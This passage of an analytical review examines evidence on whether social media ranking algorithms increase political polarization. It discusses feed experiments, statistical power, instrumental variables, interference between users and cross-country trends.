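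Milli and colleagues also measured choice by asking users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts to the chronological ones overall, but they liked the ranked feed's political posts less. The algorithm was therefore not simply showing people the political posts they would have chosen themselves.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less hostile than the ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Giving people what they say they want might therefore do little to reduce the hostile posts most likely to turn them against their opponents. However, users chose from only about 20 posts, half of which the algorithm had selected, and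 those posts may have included few polite ones from the other side.

Epstein and colleagues found that X tended to amplify posts that clashed with users' values. They also compared two feeds for each person. The accounts people followed mostly published posts that matched their personal values, such as tradition and tolerance, as did the posts they liked. But they often replied to posts that did not match, the researchers explain in an article reprinted by Stuff. They attribute the mismatch in the ranked feed to the weight X gives to replies.

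The same people therefore seem to have different preferences depending on whether a researcher looks at their follows, likes or replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that users engage more with content they disagree with, but according to the researchers' own article, that is true only of replies, which are rare.

The mismatch is more certain than the claim that replies cause it, because nobody assigned users to reply more or less. The posts that X amplified were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, and the researchers attribute this to Democrats replying to more objectionable posts. But they also found that X was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and security, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. If X did this for everyone, the feed could suit Democrats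 less well regardless of their replies. Epstein told 404 Media that more research was needed to explain the difference between the parties.

Researchers could test whether replying to disagreeable posts makes the algorithm show more of them by using bots that follow identical accounts. Some bots would reply to posts that clash with an assigned set of values, while others would only like posts that match it. If the first group's ranked feeds then contained more clashing posts, the replies would be responsible.

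Studies of paired feeds hold the follow list constant, so they miss any effect the algorithm has by changing whom users follow. If the algorithm has already led people to follow angrier accounts, the chronological feed is angrier too, and the difference between the feeds understates the algorithm's effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that creators who adapt to ranking can also change the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect on following on X, where people kept following activists they had found through the algorithm after the researchers switched it off.

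The error can also go in the other direction. Someone with a ranked feed has little reason to unfollow an account if the algorithm already hides its hostile posts. Those posts would reappear in the chronological feed that the researcher collects, even though someone who used that feed every day might have unfollowed the account. A ranked-feed user's chronological feed is therefore an imperfect substitute for the feed they would have had without ranking.

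### When past ranking has shaped today's preferences

Ranking can influence later choices through more than the accounts people follow. Suppose an algorithm shows someone angry political posts for two years, and the person comes to enjoy them. They now follow the accounts that post them, click on the posts and tell researchers that they want more. A study that begins at this point would correctly find that the person chooses the angry posts, but that would not rule out an effect of the algorithm, which helped create the preference.

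This objection applies to the YouTube study. Its viewing histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, and YouTube had changed its recommendations substantially in 2019. Some of the heavy viewers of far-right channels may have discovered those channels through the earlier system and then kept returning by choice. Others may have held far-right views long before they used YouTube, and researchers can't use the histories to distinguish the two groups. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their results apply only to the period after 2019, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old algorithm.

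To measure how ranking changes preferences, researchers need people whose past exposure differed by chance. Twitter's experiment met this condition by randomly assigning new accounts to a ranked or chronological feed on the day they opened. After a few years, researchers could have shown both groups the same posts and recorded which ones they chose. If the ranked group had picked more hostile posts, the difference would have been an effect of ranking on their tastes, even though users made the choices themselves.

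## Statistical precision, selective reporting and re-analysis

A well-designed study can still miss a real effect if it has too little data, and a researcher who tries enough analyses will find effects that do not exist. Both problems are serious in research on platforms because experiments have found only small effects.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

Power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance test. With two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest effect they can then detect, in standard deviations, is roughly:

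smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total, for 80% of estimates to be significant.

With 2,000 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is 0.09 s.d., about three times the estimated effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks. Detecting an effect of 0.027 s.d., as Stray and colleagues did, takes about 21,500 people per group (2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.027)²).

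A baseline survey considerably reduces the required sample size. If people's answers before and after the change have a correlation of *r*, controlling for the earlier answers multiplies that size by 1 − *r*².

| Correlation with the baseline answer | People per group needed to detect 0.027 s.d. |
|---|---|
| No baseline survey | 21,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,100 |
| 0.8 | 7,700 |
| 0.9 | 4,100 |

Subtracting the baseline, as in difference-in-differences, instead multiplies the required sample by 2 × (1 − *r*). This is almost as good when the correlation is 0.8, but it adds more noise than it removes when the correlation is below 0.5.

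Partial exposure increases the sample size a study needs. If an instrument gives only 20% of people access to a platform, and access changes their attitudes by 0.027 s.d., the average difference between the groups is 0.0054 s.d. Without a baseline survey, a researcher would need about 540,000 people per group to detect that difference.

Multiplying a published study's standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, whatever its design. The Italian study of Facebook's 2018 ranking change had a standard error of about 0.05 s.d., so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 s.d. or more. If the true effect was 0.03 s.d., any statistically significant increase in the study's estimates would have been at least three times the true effect.

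### When exposure varies only between states

The formula assumes that each respondent adds separate information. This is not true when exposure varies only between states, because people in the same state also share its newspapers, candidates and economy. Suppose a researcher surveys 2,000 people in each of 50 states, half of which have a law that makes broadband cheaper. If differences between states account for just 1% of the variation in thermometer gaps, the survey is worth far fewer than 100,000 independent respondents:

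effective sample = 100,000 ÷ (1 + 1,999 × 0.01) ≈ 4,800

The smallest detectable difference between the two groups of states is then about 0.08 s.d., rather than the 0.018 s.d. that the formula gives for 100,000 people. Surveying ten times as many people in each state would raise the effective sample size to only about 5,000.

Clustering the standard errors accounts for this. The calculation adds up the errors within each state before measuring their spread, so a state where everyone is unexpectedly hostile counts as one independent error rather than 2,000. The estimate stays the same, but its margin of error usually grows. Lal and colleagues recommend clustering at the level where the instrument varies.

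Clustered standard errors can still be too small when there are few clusters. Researchers can check them with a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw whole states at random, with replacement, and see how much the estimate varies across draws.

### Weak instruments

Using an instrument adds further uncertainty because the estimate is one uncertain number divided by another. Suppose, as in the earlier example of cheaper cable, that a rule raises internet access by 0.2 and the thermometer gap by 0.5 points. The estimated effect of access is then 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5 points. If the rule's true effect on access could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the same 0.5 points would imply an effect of between 5 and 1.7 points.

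With one instrument, the first-stage *F*-statistic is the square of the ratio of the first-stage coefficient to its standard error. If the standard error in the example is 0.05, *F* is (0.2 ÷ 0.05)² = 16, which passes the usual threshold of 10. But according to research that Lal and colleagues cite, the standard significance test is guaranteed to keep its 5% error rate only if *F* exceeds about 105. Other econometricians consider the standard test reliable when there is a single instrument and the errors are independent.

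An Anderson-Rubin interval avoids the division by testing one possible effect at a time. If access added 4 points, subtracting 4 points from everyone with access should leave no difference between regions with and without the rule. In the example, it leaves 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.3 points. Suppose the estimate of the rule's effect on the thermometer gap has a standard error of 0.2, and its error is unrelated to the first-stage error. The remaining difference then has a standard error of 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance, and the interval includes 4 points. An effect of 8 points would leave −1.1 points with a standard error of 0.45, which is too far from zero, so the interval excludes 8 points.

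Repeating this for every possible effect gives an interval from 0.5 to 6.1 points, while the usual method gives 0.2 to 4.8. If the first-stage standard error were 0.12, *F* would be 2.8 and the Anderson-Rubin interval would have no upper limit. The data would then be consistent with the rule having no effect on access.

### The re-analysis of 67 papers

Lal and colleagues examined articles published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2022 that used an instrumental variable. Of the 114 that met their criteria, they could reproduce a main result from 67, which contained 70 designs. Incomplete data was the main reason they could not reproduce the others.

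| Test | Share of designs not significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| As originally published | 10% |
| Anderson-Rubin | 17% |
| Bootstrap, two versions | 19% and 27% |
| Test with a stricter threshold when *F* is low (54 designs with one instrument) | 35% |

Most of the significant results therefore remained significant under the Anderson-Rubin test. The 35% represents 19 designs, only 7 of which lost significance because of the stricter threshold. The *F*-statistic was below 10 in 11% of all designs, and 17% had been published without one.

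A bigger concern is that instruments tend to give larger estimates than ordinary regression. The median ratio was 3.4, and in about a third of designs the instrumental estimate was at least five times as large. Yet researchers usually use an instrument because they worry that ordinary regression exaggerates the effect. Researchers said they expected ordinary regression to give too small an estimate in only 21% of the studies.

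Lal and colleagues consider four explanations:

- The instrument affects the outcome in other ways, and a weak first stage magnifies the resulting error.
- Researchers and journals favour significant results. The standard error with an instrument was typically 3.8 times as large as without one, so an estimate had to be much larger to be significant.
- Compliers respond more strongly than other people.
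- Researchers measured exposure badly, which pulls ordinary regression estimates towards zero.

They blame mainly the first, made worse by the second. The gap between the two kinds of estimate grew as the first stage got weaker, but only in the 58 designs without a randomized instrument. In simulations, differences between compliers and others had to be implausibly large to explain the gap. The case against measurement error is weaker. It rests partly on only four articles giving measurement error as their reason for using an instrument, and researchers can have badly measured data without mentioning it.

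### What happened to the broadband study

The sample includes Lelkes and colleagues' study of broadband and partisan hostility, whose main instrument varies only between 48 states. Treating all 114,803 respondents as independent gives a first-stage *F* of 9,526. Clustering by state reduces it to 11.2, and bootstrapping whole states reduces it to 7.5.

| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval | *P* |
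|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.010 | 0.18 |
| Instrument, usual test | 0.032 | 0.004 to 0.059 | 0.03 |
| Instrument, Anderson-Rubin | 0.032 | 0.004 to 0.073 | 0.03 |
| Instrument, stricter threshold | 0.032 | −0.014 to 0.077 | 0.18 |

The Anderson-Rubin test is more reliable here because it remains valid with a weak instrument and does not need an adjusted threshold. It supports the finding that hostility was higher where the laws favoured broadband, but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. For the growth in providers between 2004 and 2008, the interval implies that the gap between a person's ratings of the two candidates widened by between 0.4 and 7 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

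The ordinary least squares estimate is about an eighth of the instrumental-variables estimate, though it falls just inside the Anderson-Rubin interval. Measurement error is a reasonable explanation for the gap, since the number of providers in a county only roughly measures who had broadband at home. A failure of the exclusion restriction could also produce it.

The re-analysis also explains why the published figures did not fit together. When every respondent has equal weight, the first-stage coefficient is 0.104, about twice the published county figure of 0.053. Dividing the reduced form by 0.104 gives the published effect of 0.032. Readers can check this because Lelkes and colleagues made their data and code public, although they had not preregistered their analysis.

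### Selective reporting

Researchers who study platforms have many events, time windows and outcomes to choose from, and no outcome is standard. *The role of (social) media in political polarization*, a systematic review of 94 articles, found that researchers do not define ideological and affective polarization clearly or measure them consistently.

A researcher who can choose among five events, four outcomes and three time windows has 60 possible analyses. If the platform had no effect on any outcome and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 95%. Even an honest researcher who looks at a graph and then picks the window where the change seems clearest has, in effect, tried all the windows.

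Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true effect is 0.03 s.d. and each study has a standard error of 0.03, about one study in six will be significant. The significant estimates in the right direction will be at least 0.059 s.d., almost double the true effect. A reader who sees only the significant studies will think the effect is larger and better established than it is.

The main remedy for selective reporting is pre-registration, in which the researcher publishes a dated plan naming the event, outcome, time window, comparison group and main model before seeing the results. It works best for a future survey or company records that the researcher has not yet received. It works less well for a past event with public data, because the researcher may already know roughly what the results will be.

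Stray and colleagues pre-registered ten main outcomes and a plan to combine all five algorithms, which prevented them from presenting only the two that worked best. But with ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so it would require *P* < 0.005. Their polarization result, reported as *P* < 0.05, would probably not meet that standard. The standard may be too strict, since they designed or chose four of the five algorithms to reduce polarization.

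Pre-registration also affects how researchers describe borderline results. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook may have reduced reported votes for Trump, but they state in the abstract that this effect missed their pre-registered threshold.

Tests with false dates also help, but they must repeat the researcher's whole search. A researcher who tries ten windows around the real date and reports the largest effect should do the same at each false date. Comparing the largest of ten effects with a single estimate at each false date would make the real result look much more unusual than it is.

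A specification curve shows the estimates from every reasonable combination of analytic choices, ordered from smallest to largest. If a study has four possible sets of control variables, three windows and two outcome measures, the curve has 24 estimates, and a reader can see whether the published estimate is typical. Because all 24 use the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 24 independent studies. If they all leave out an important control variable, they can all be wrong in the same way.

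### Precise and uninformative nulls

A nonsignificant result can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. Two hypothetical studies with the same estimate show the difference.

| | Estimated effect on affective polarization | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Study A | −0.01 s.d. | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Study B | −0.01 s.d. | −0.25 to 0.23 |

Suppose a regulator cares about effects of 0.05 s.d. or more. Study A rules out effects that large. Study B is compatible with a fall in affective polarization that would undo about twelve years of its rise in the US, and with a rise nearly as large. Researchers should choose the smallest effect that matters before they see the results, because almost any null result can look informative if the threshold is large enough.

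*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) is closer to Study A. The researchers removed political ads for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found no detectable effect on polarization. If half of the users in each sample lost their ads, the study could have detected effects as small as 0.03 to 0.035 standard deviations, even without a baseline survey.

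In a less precise French experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate Facebook during the 2022 presidential election and found no overall effect on political or social polarization among 2,246 participants. They say the study had 80% power to detect "very small" effects of 0.14 s.d., but that is more than four times the 2020 estimate for leaving Facebook, so the French result does not contradict that estimate. Many of those paid to leave also kept using Facebook. In the middle survey, only 35% to 38% of them said they had not checked their feed at all, though some may have misunderstood the question.

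A null result that is precise for one question can be uninformative for another. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization* argues that Meta's 2020 experiments were too small a test of whether social media has contributed substantially to US polarization. The experiments could rule out fairly small effects of a temporary change to the feed, but the theory concerns a national rise in polarization of 1.1 standard deviations.

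### Replications and meta-analyses

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) defines a finding as robust if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it appears again in new data. By these definitions, the re-analysis of the Twitter and hate crime data tested robustness.

The French experiment, by Arceneaux and colleagues, replicated the main elements of two earlier deactivation experiments that had produced opposite results. Leaving Facebook had reduced partisan polarization in the United States in 2018, but in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019 it had made people more hostile to other ethnic groups. The Bosnian result may reflect the country, the kind of hostility measured or the timing, since the study took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide.

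A meta-analysis combines such studies, usually weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. If one study finds −0.10 s.d. with a standard error of 0.05, and another finds −0.03 s.d. with a standard error of 0.015, the second gets about eleven times the weight and the weighted average is −0.036 s.d. This average is hard to interpret if the true effects differ between countries, and it will be too large in magnitude if studies without significant results remain unpublished.

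Researchers do not yet appear to have published a meta-analysis of how platforms affect polarization. The closest recent one is *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which combines results from 77 treatments intended to reduce partisan hostility in the United States. The treatments reduced hostility by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect faded within two weeks. According to Stray and colleagues, most were single interactions rather than lasting changes to a feed, so the average is little evidence of what a platform could achieve. The rapid fading is still a reason to survey people more than once after a platform change or outage.

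In its planned *Deactivation Experiment*, CSMaP would collect more comparable data by asking people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks. With 8,000 participants in two equal groups, the experiment could detect an average effect of about 0.06 s.d. without baseline controls. If the countries had equal samples, each would have about 350 participants, and the smallest detectable effect within one country would be about 0.3 s.d.

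## From an estimate for some users to a claim about society

Studies that compare whole regions often find that the internet or a platform did harm, while experiments on individual users mostly find little effect on polarization. People have drawn broad conclusions from both. When Meta's 2020 experiments came out, Meta executive Clegg (2023) wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that research was finding little evidence that key features of the company's platforms alone cause affective polarization. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* that social media and internet use had both increased polarization in established democracies, though they cite only two causal studies for this.

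### What experiments on individuals leave out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments on scattered individuals can't measure a platform's effect on society. Their main reason is interference. Someone who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who use it, reads journalists who find stories on it, and votes for politicians who campaign on it.

Imagine a country where everyone uses a platform. Using it adds 1 point to a person's own thermometer gap, and living among other users adds up to 4 more:

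gap = 40 + 1 × (own use) + 4 × (share of other people who use it)

| | From own use | From other people's use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the platform | 1 | 4 | 45 |
| One person leaves | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| Everyone leaves | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Researchers who pay 1,000 people to leave the platform would find an average gap of 44 points among them and 45 among those who stay, and would estimate an effect of 1 point. That estimate is right for one person who leaves while everyone else stays. But if the platform shut down, the average gap would fall by 5 points. A bigger experiment of the same kind would not measure that drop. If a random half of the country left, the leavers would average 42 and the others 43, still a difference of 1 point.

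Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls these the effects of a local and a global intervention. Felton's subject is teenagers' mental health, but several of the ways some people's social media use affects others apply to polarization too: users pass content on to non-users, one person's state of mind affects another's, and institutions adapt to a public that is online. Vaccine researchers face the same problem, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many people nearby are vaccinated.

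Effects may also appear only above a threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare society to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few random substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases, the treated and control substations look the same, so a researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that demand has no effect.

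Individual experiments leave out the effect through other people, but that effect may be small or beneficial. If people became less hostile because their friends met supporters of the other party online, the 4 in the example might be −1, and a shutdown would have no net effect.

### Effects that outlast their cause

Most of these experiments take something away from people who have used it for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Felton similarly distinguishes joining from quitting, and notes that researchers have to study the two in different people, since nobody can quit a platform they have never used.

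A short experiment can even show the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them.

The experiment on X partly supports this argument, because switching the algorithm on changed political opinions and switching it off did not change them back. But dislike of the other party may be less durable than opinions or vocabulary. When researchers reduced it with one-off treatments, the effect was gone within two weeks. If feelings adjust that quickly to what people have recently seen, six weeks off Facebook in 2020 should have been long enough to undo much of its direct effect. I therefore find interference a more convincing explanation for the small experimental results than lasting changes in each user.

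### How politicians and creators respond to ranking

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes an effect that experiments on users' feeds cannot detect. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn which ones spread, and what they post gradually changes the supply for everyone. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues that this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

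Suppose that 10% of politicians' posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking, and that politicians responded by raising that share to 20%. Ranking also moves hostile posts up the feed, so they make up 24% of the politicians' posts that users see. Researchers who give some users a chronological feed would compare 24% with 20%, but without ranking the share would have stayed at 10%.

Evidence on the size of this effect is limited. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Frimer and colleagues, who measured a 23% increase in incivility among US politicians and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. But nobody assigned that feedback at random. Worsening conflicts between politicians may have made them ruder and their supporters keener on rudeness. Likes and shares would also reward uncivil tweets in a chronological feed, so even if politicians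 did learn incivility from feedback, the cause might be the platform in general and not its ranking.

### What the regional studies measured

Regional studies have an advantage here because they include effects that spread between people in the same place. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a "relatively consistent and concerning pattern" in quasi-experimental results, but they combine results on hate crime, trust, support for populists and polarization. Results on feelings between the parties are much less consistent. Broadband seems to have widened the gap in Americans' ratings of presidential candidates, but Twitter's early spread from the 2007 festival did not widen the gap in approval of candidates. VKontakte increased protest in Russia with no sign of greater polarization.

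The studies of broadband and 3G that found more polarization don't isolate the effects of social media or feed ranking. The lightning estimates apply only to places where lightning affected 3G coverage.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues reply that observational studies depend on different assumptions, so agreement between them is unlikely to come from a single mistake. This is a good argument when the designs are unrelated, but several of these studies share an instrument, and selective publication can exaggerate many estimates at once. Agreement between the studies would not reveal either problem.

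Regional studies also miss part of the effect on society. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points in the earlier example come from people in the same region, and the other 2 from national politicians and broadcasters. The national part reaches every region, so a comparison between regions leaves it out:

| Comparison | Effects included | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in the same region | Own use | 1 |
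| Regions in the same country | Own use and local people | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The whole country with and without the platform | Own use, local people, politicians and media | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |

If a regional study finds an effect of 3 points and an experiment finds 1, the difference could come from interference between users, or from an instrument that also affects polarization other than through the platform and so adds 2 points of error. To tell which, researchers would have to use both methods to measure the same outcome on the same platform in the same period, which they do not appear to have done.

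### Polarization by age group

Another approach is to look at who became more polarized. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combines nine measures from US election surveys into an index. The measures include thermometer ratings, voting for the same party in different races and how closely people's ideology matches their party.

| | Aged 18–39 | Aged 75 and over | All adults |
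|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index, 1996–2012 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Used social media in 2012 | 80% | Under 20% | |

Polarization grew most among the people who used social media least. In a later version with data up to 2016, which the researchers summarised for the Cato Institute (2017), the polarization index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those under 40. This gap is smaller than in the earlier version, but the older group now includes younger people and the index has one fewer measure.

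According to Polarization Research Lab's *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, the later analysis attributes at most 17% of the rise to internet use. The summary also notes two weaknesses, that the researchers predicted people's internet use from a few demographic traits and that two of the eight measures, straight-ticket voting and issue consistency, rose more among likely internet users. An average of all eight measures can hide such differences.

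The main objection is that platforms can affect people who don't use them. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that young people polarized online could influence older relatives, or lead politicians and television channels to take more extreme positions. In the example with direct and indirect effects, if half of all adults use the platform, everyone gets 2 points from other people's use. Young adults, 80% of whom use it, get another 0.8 on average from their own use, and old people get another 0.2. The totals are 2.8 and 2.2, so the platform could polarize both groups by similar amounts even though only young adults use it much.

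Indirect effects can therefore explain why older people became more polarized, but unless those effects were stronger for older people, they can't explain why polarization rose much more among them than among the young. The effects could have been stronger if, for example, platforms made cable news more partisan and older people watched more of it. In the Cato summary, the researchers say indirect effects would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

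Changes in the makeup of the population may explain some of the rise in polarization. *Demographic Change and Political Polarization in the United States* (Boxell, 2018) estimates that they account for 25% to 59% of the increase between 1984 and 2016. This estimate assumes that each demographic group's tendency to be polarized stayed the same, but the age data show that it rose for some groups.

### Trends in twelve countries

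In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro used 149 surveys to compare twelve countries over about four decades. In the United States, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, an increase of 1.08 standard deviations. Polarization rose more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

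All of these countries got the internet and social media, so a large, uniform effect would be hard to reconcile with the decline in polarization in six of them. Polarization also did not grow faster in countries where the share of people getting news online grew faster. The strongest association was with polarization among politicians (*P* = 0.011).

After 2000, however, polarization rose in every country except Britain and Germany, and the US trend increased from 2.8 points a decade to 9.3. Only the American rise and the German fall were statistically significant, partly because most countries had just three to seven surveys in that period. The researchers fitted one straight line before 2000 and another after it, so the increase in the US trend can't be dated precisely enough to tell whether it began before Facebook launched in 2004.

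Polarization among politicians may be part of the social media explanation rather than an alternative to it. If politicians learn to be more extreme because of how a platform ranks posts, and voters then become more hostile, that added hostility is part of the platform's effect. A comparison that held politicians' behaviour constant would leave it out. With only twelve countries, researchers can't distinguish this indirect effect from a change in politics unrelated to platforms.

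### Scaling up from 0.03 standard deviations

Meta's three feed experiments found effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, made a rough estimate for the Integrity Institute that social media's aggregate effect is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

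That gives at most 0.3 to 0.6 s.d., or 27% to 55% of the national rise. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the entire rise, but this would require a multiplier of about 37 (1.1 ÷ 0.03). Since 0.03 is an upper limit, the true effect in the experiments could be smaller. If it was 0.005, the same multipliers of 10 to 20 would give only 0.05 to 0.1 s.d.

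Cunningham names six factors. The table shows how much evidence there is for each, with my reading of what "category" and "population" mean.

| Factor | How the experiments differ from society | What researchers have measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | They cut political content by about 15%, not 100% | The 15%, and the effect of leaving Facebook | Whether removing more has a proportional effect |
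| Breadth | Friends and family kept the ordinary feed | Nothing for polarization | The whole effect through other people |
| Duration | They lasted months, not years | Effects over up to six months | Whether effects build up, level off or fade |
| Timing | Facebook had already reduced partisan content | A fall of about 24% in the untrustworthy share of news views | The effect in an ordinary year |
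| Category | They changed one platform at a time | Similar effects of leaving Facebook and Instagram | Effects of YouTube, TikTok and others |
| Population | Participants were volunteers | How volunteers differ from other users in recorded traits | How everyone else would respond |

The deactivation experiment tests the depth factor. If a 15% cut in political content reduced polarization by 0.03 s.d. and the effect were proportional, removing all of it would reduce polarization by 0.2 s.d. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization by 0.031 s.d., with a margin of error of about 0.03, so 0.2 is far too high. Either the feed changes had effects much smaller than 0.03 s.d., or the effect does not grow in proportion to the content removed. Starting from the deactivation estimate and dropping the depth factor would be safer, although people who left Facebook spent some of the freed time on other platforms.

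Duration could make the largest difference. Cunningham counts 1.5 months of exposure, although the feed changes lasted about three months. Ten years is 80 times as long as 1.5 months, and multiplying that by a proportional depth factor would give over 500. A total multiplier of 10 or 20 therefore assumes that effects level off or fade, but no experiment has shown how quickly they do.

A study's timing could raise or lower its estimate. Bagchi and colleagues documented emergency measures that may have made Facebook less polarizing than usual, but they did not show how much those measures affected polarization. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, adds that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments because the platforms have changed so much. Instagram, for instance, moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 under pressure from TikTok.

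The population factor could even be below 1. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite figures of around 70% for social media use in North America. If the direct effect on users is 0.03 s.d., the average direct effect across the population is about 0.02.

Cunningham doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise in US polarization, for reasons that don't depend on the multiplier. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, partisan talk also spreads through cable television and radio, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. So the calculation is best read as showing only that the experiments don't rule out a large effect.

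### Randomising whole communities

To measure how a platform affects users through other people, researchers need to change the platform for whole groups of people who influence each other. Felton recommends cluster-randomized trials, which assign groups such as schools or towns instead of individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that a participant's friends and family on the platform should all get the same version. They know of no experiment that has done this.

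A more informative version randomises twice. Researchers first assign each town a share of users who will get the change, and then choose those users at random. In the example where 2 points come from local people and 2 from national politics, an experiment that took people off the platform would give these average gaps:

| Share of the town taken off the platform | People still on it | People taken off it |
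|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | |
| Half | 44 | 43 |
| All | | 42 |

Comparing people who left the platform with those who stayed in the half-treated towns gives the direct effect, 1 point. Those who stayed have a gap of 44, compared with 45 for people in untreated towns, so having half their neighbours leave reduced their gap by 1 point. Comparing fully treated with untreated towns gives the total local effect, 3 points.

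Such an experiment would be feasible for a large company. With 100 respondents in each of 200 towns, half of the towns fully treated, and 1% of the variation in thermometer gaps lying between towns, the survey would be about as precise as one with 10,000 independent respondents. It could detect a difference of about 0.06 s.d., or 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 30, even without a baseline survey. Effects would still spread between towns, because people have friends elsewhere. The company could reduce this by grouping users by whom they interact with instead of where they live.

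Politicians and national media would respond very little to a change in a hundred towns. A platform could study their response by randomising authors. For example, it could stop rewarding angry replies when it ranks posts by a randomly chosen group of politicians and creators, then compare how hostile their later posts are with posts by those not chosen. Because authors copy each other, this comparison would probably underestimate the effect of changing the ranking for everyone.

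Bak-Coleman and colleagues would connect such results with simulations. Researchers have done this for misinformation, using a model of how posts spread during the 2020 US election. The model predicted that Twitter's user-written fact-checks would barely reduce exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts had already spread many posts before a fact-check appeared. Later observational data supported this prediction. A similar model of polarization would need an estimate of how much one person's hostility increases another's, which the two-stage experiment would provide.

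When a country changes its rules for everyone, researchers can detect effects that even a town experiment misses. The Australian government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, and Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that other countries may treat the change as a trial. If most users kept the new default, Australian politicians and creators would gain much less from posts that rank well, and researchers could see whether these people wrote differently.

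But Australia is a single country, and its users would still see foreign posts written for ranked feeds. New Zealand is the obvious comparison, but its polarization has risen by an estimated 3.4 points a decade since 2000, compared with 0.5 in Australia. Neither estimate is precise, so it is unclear whether the two countries were moving in parallel. Researchers could learn more by asking the same survey questions in both countries several times before the default changes.
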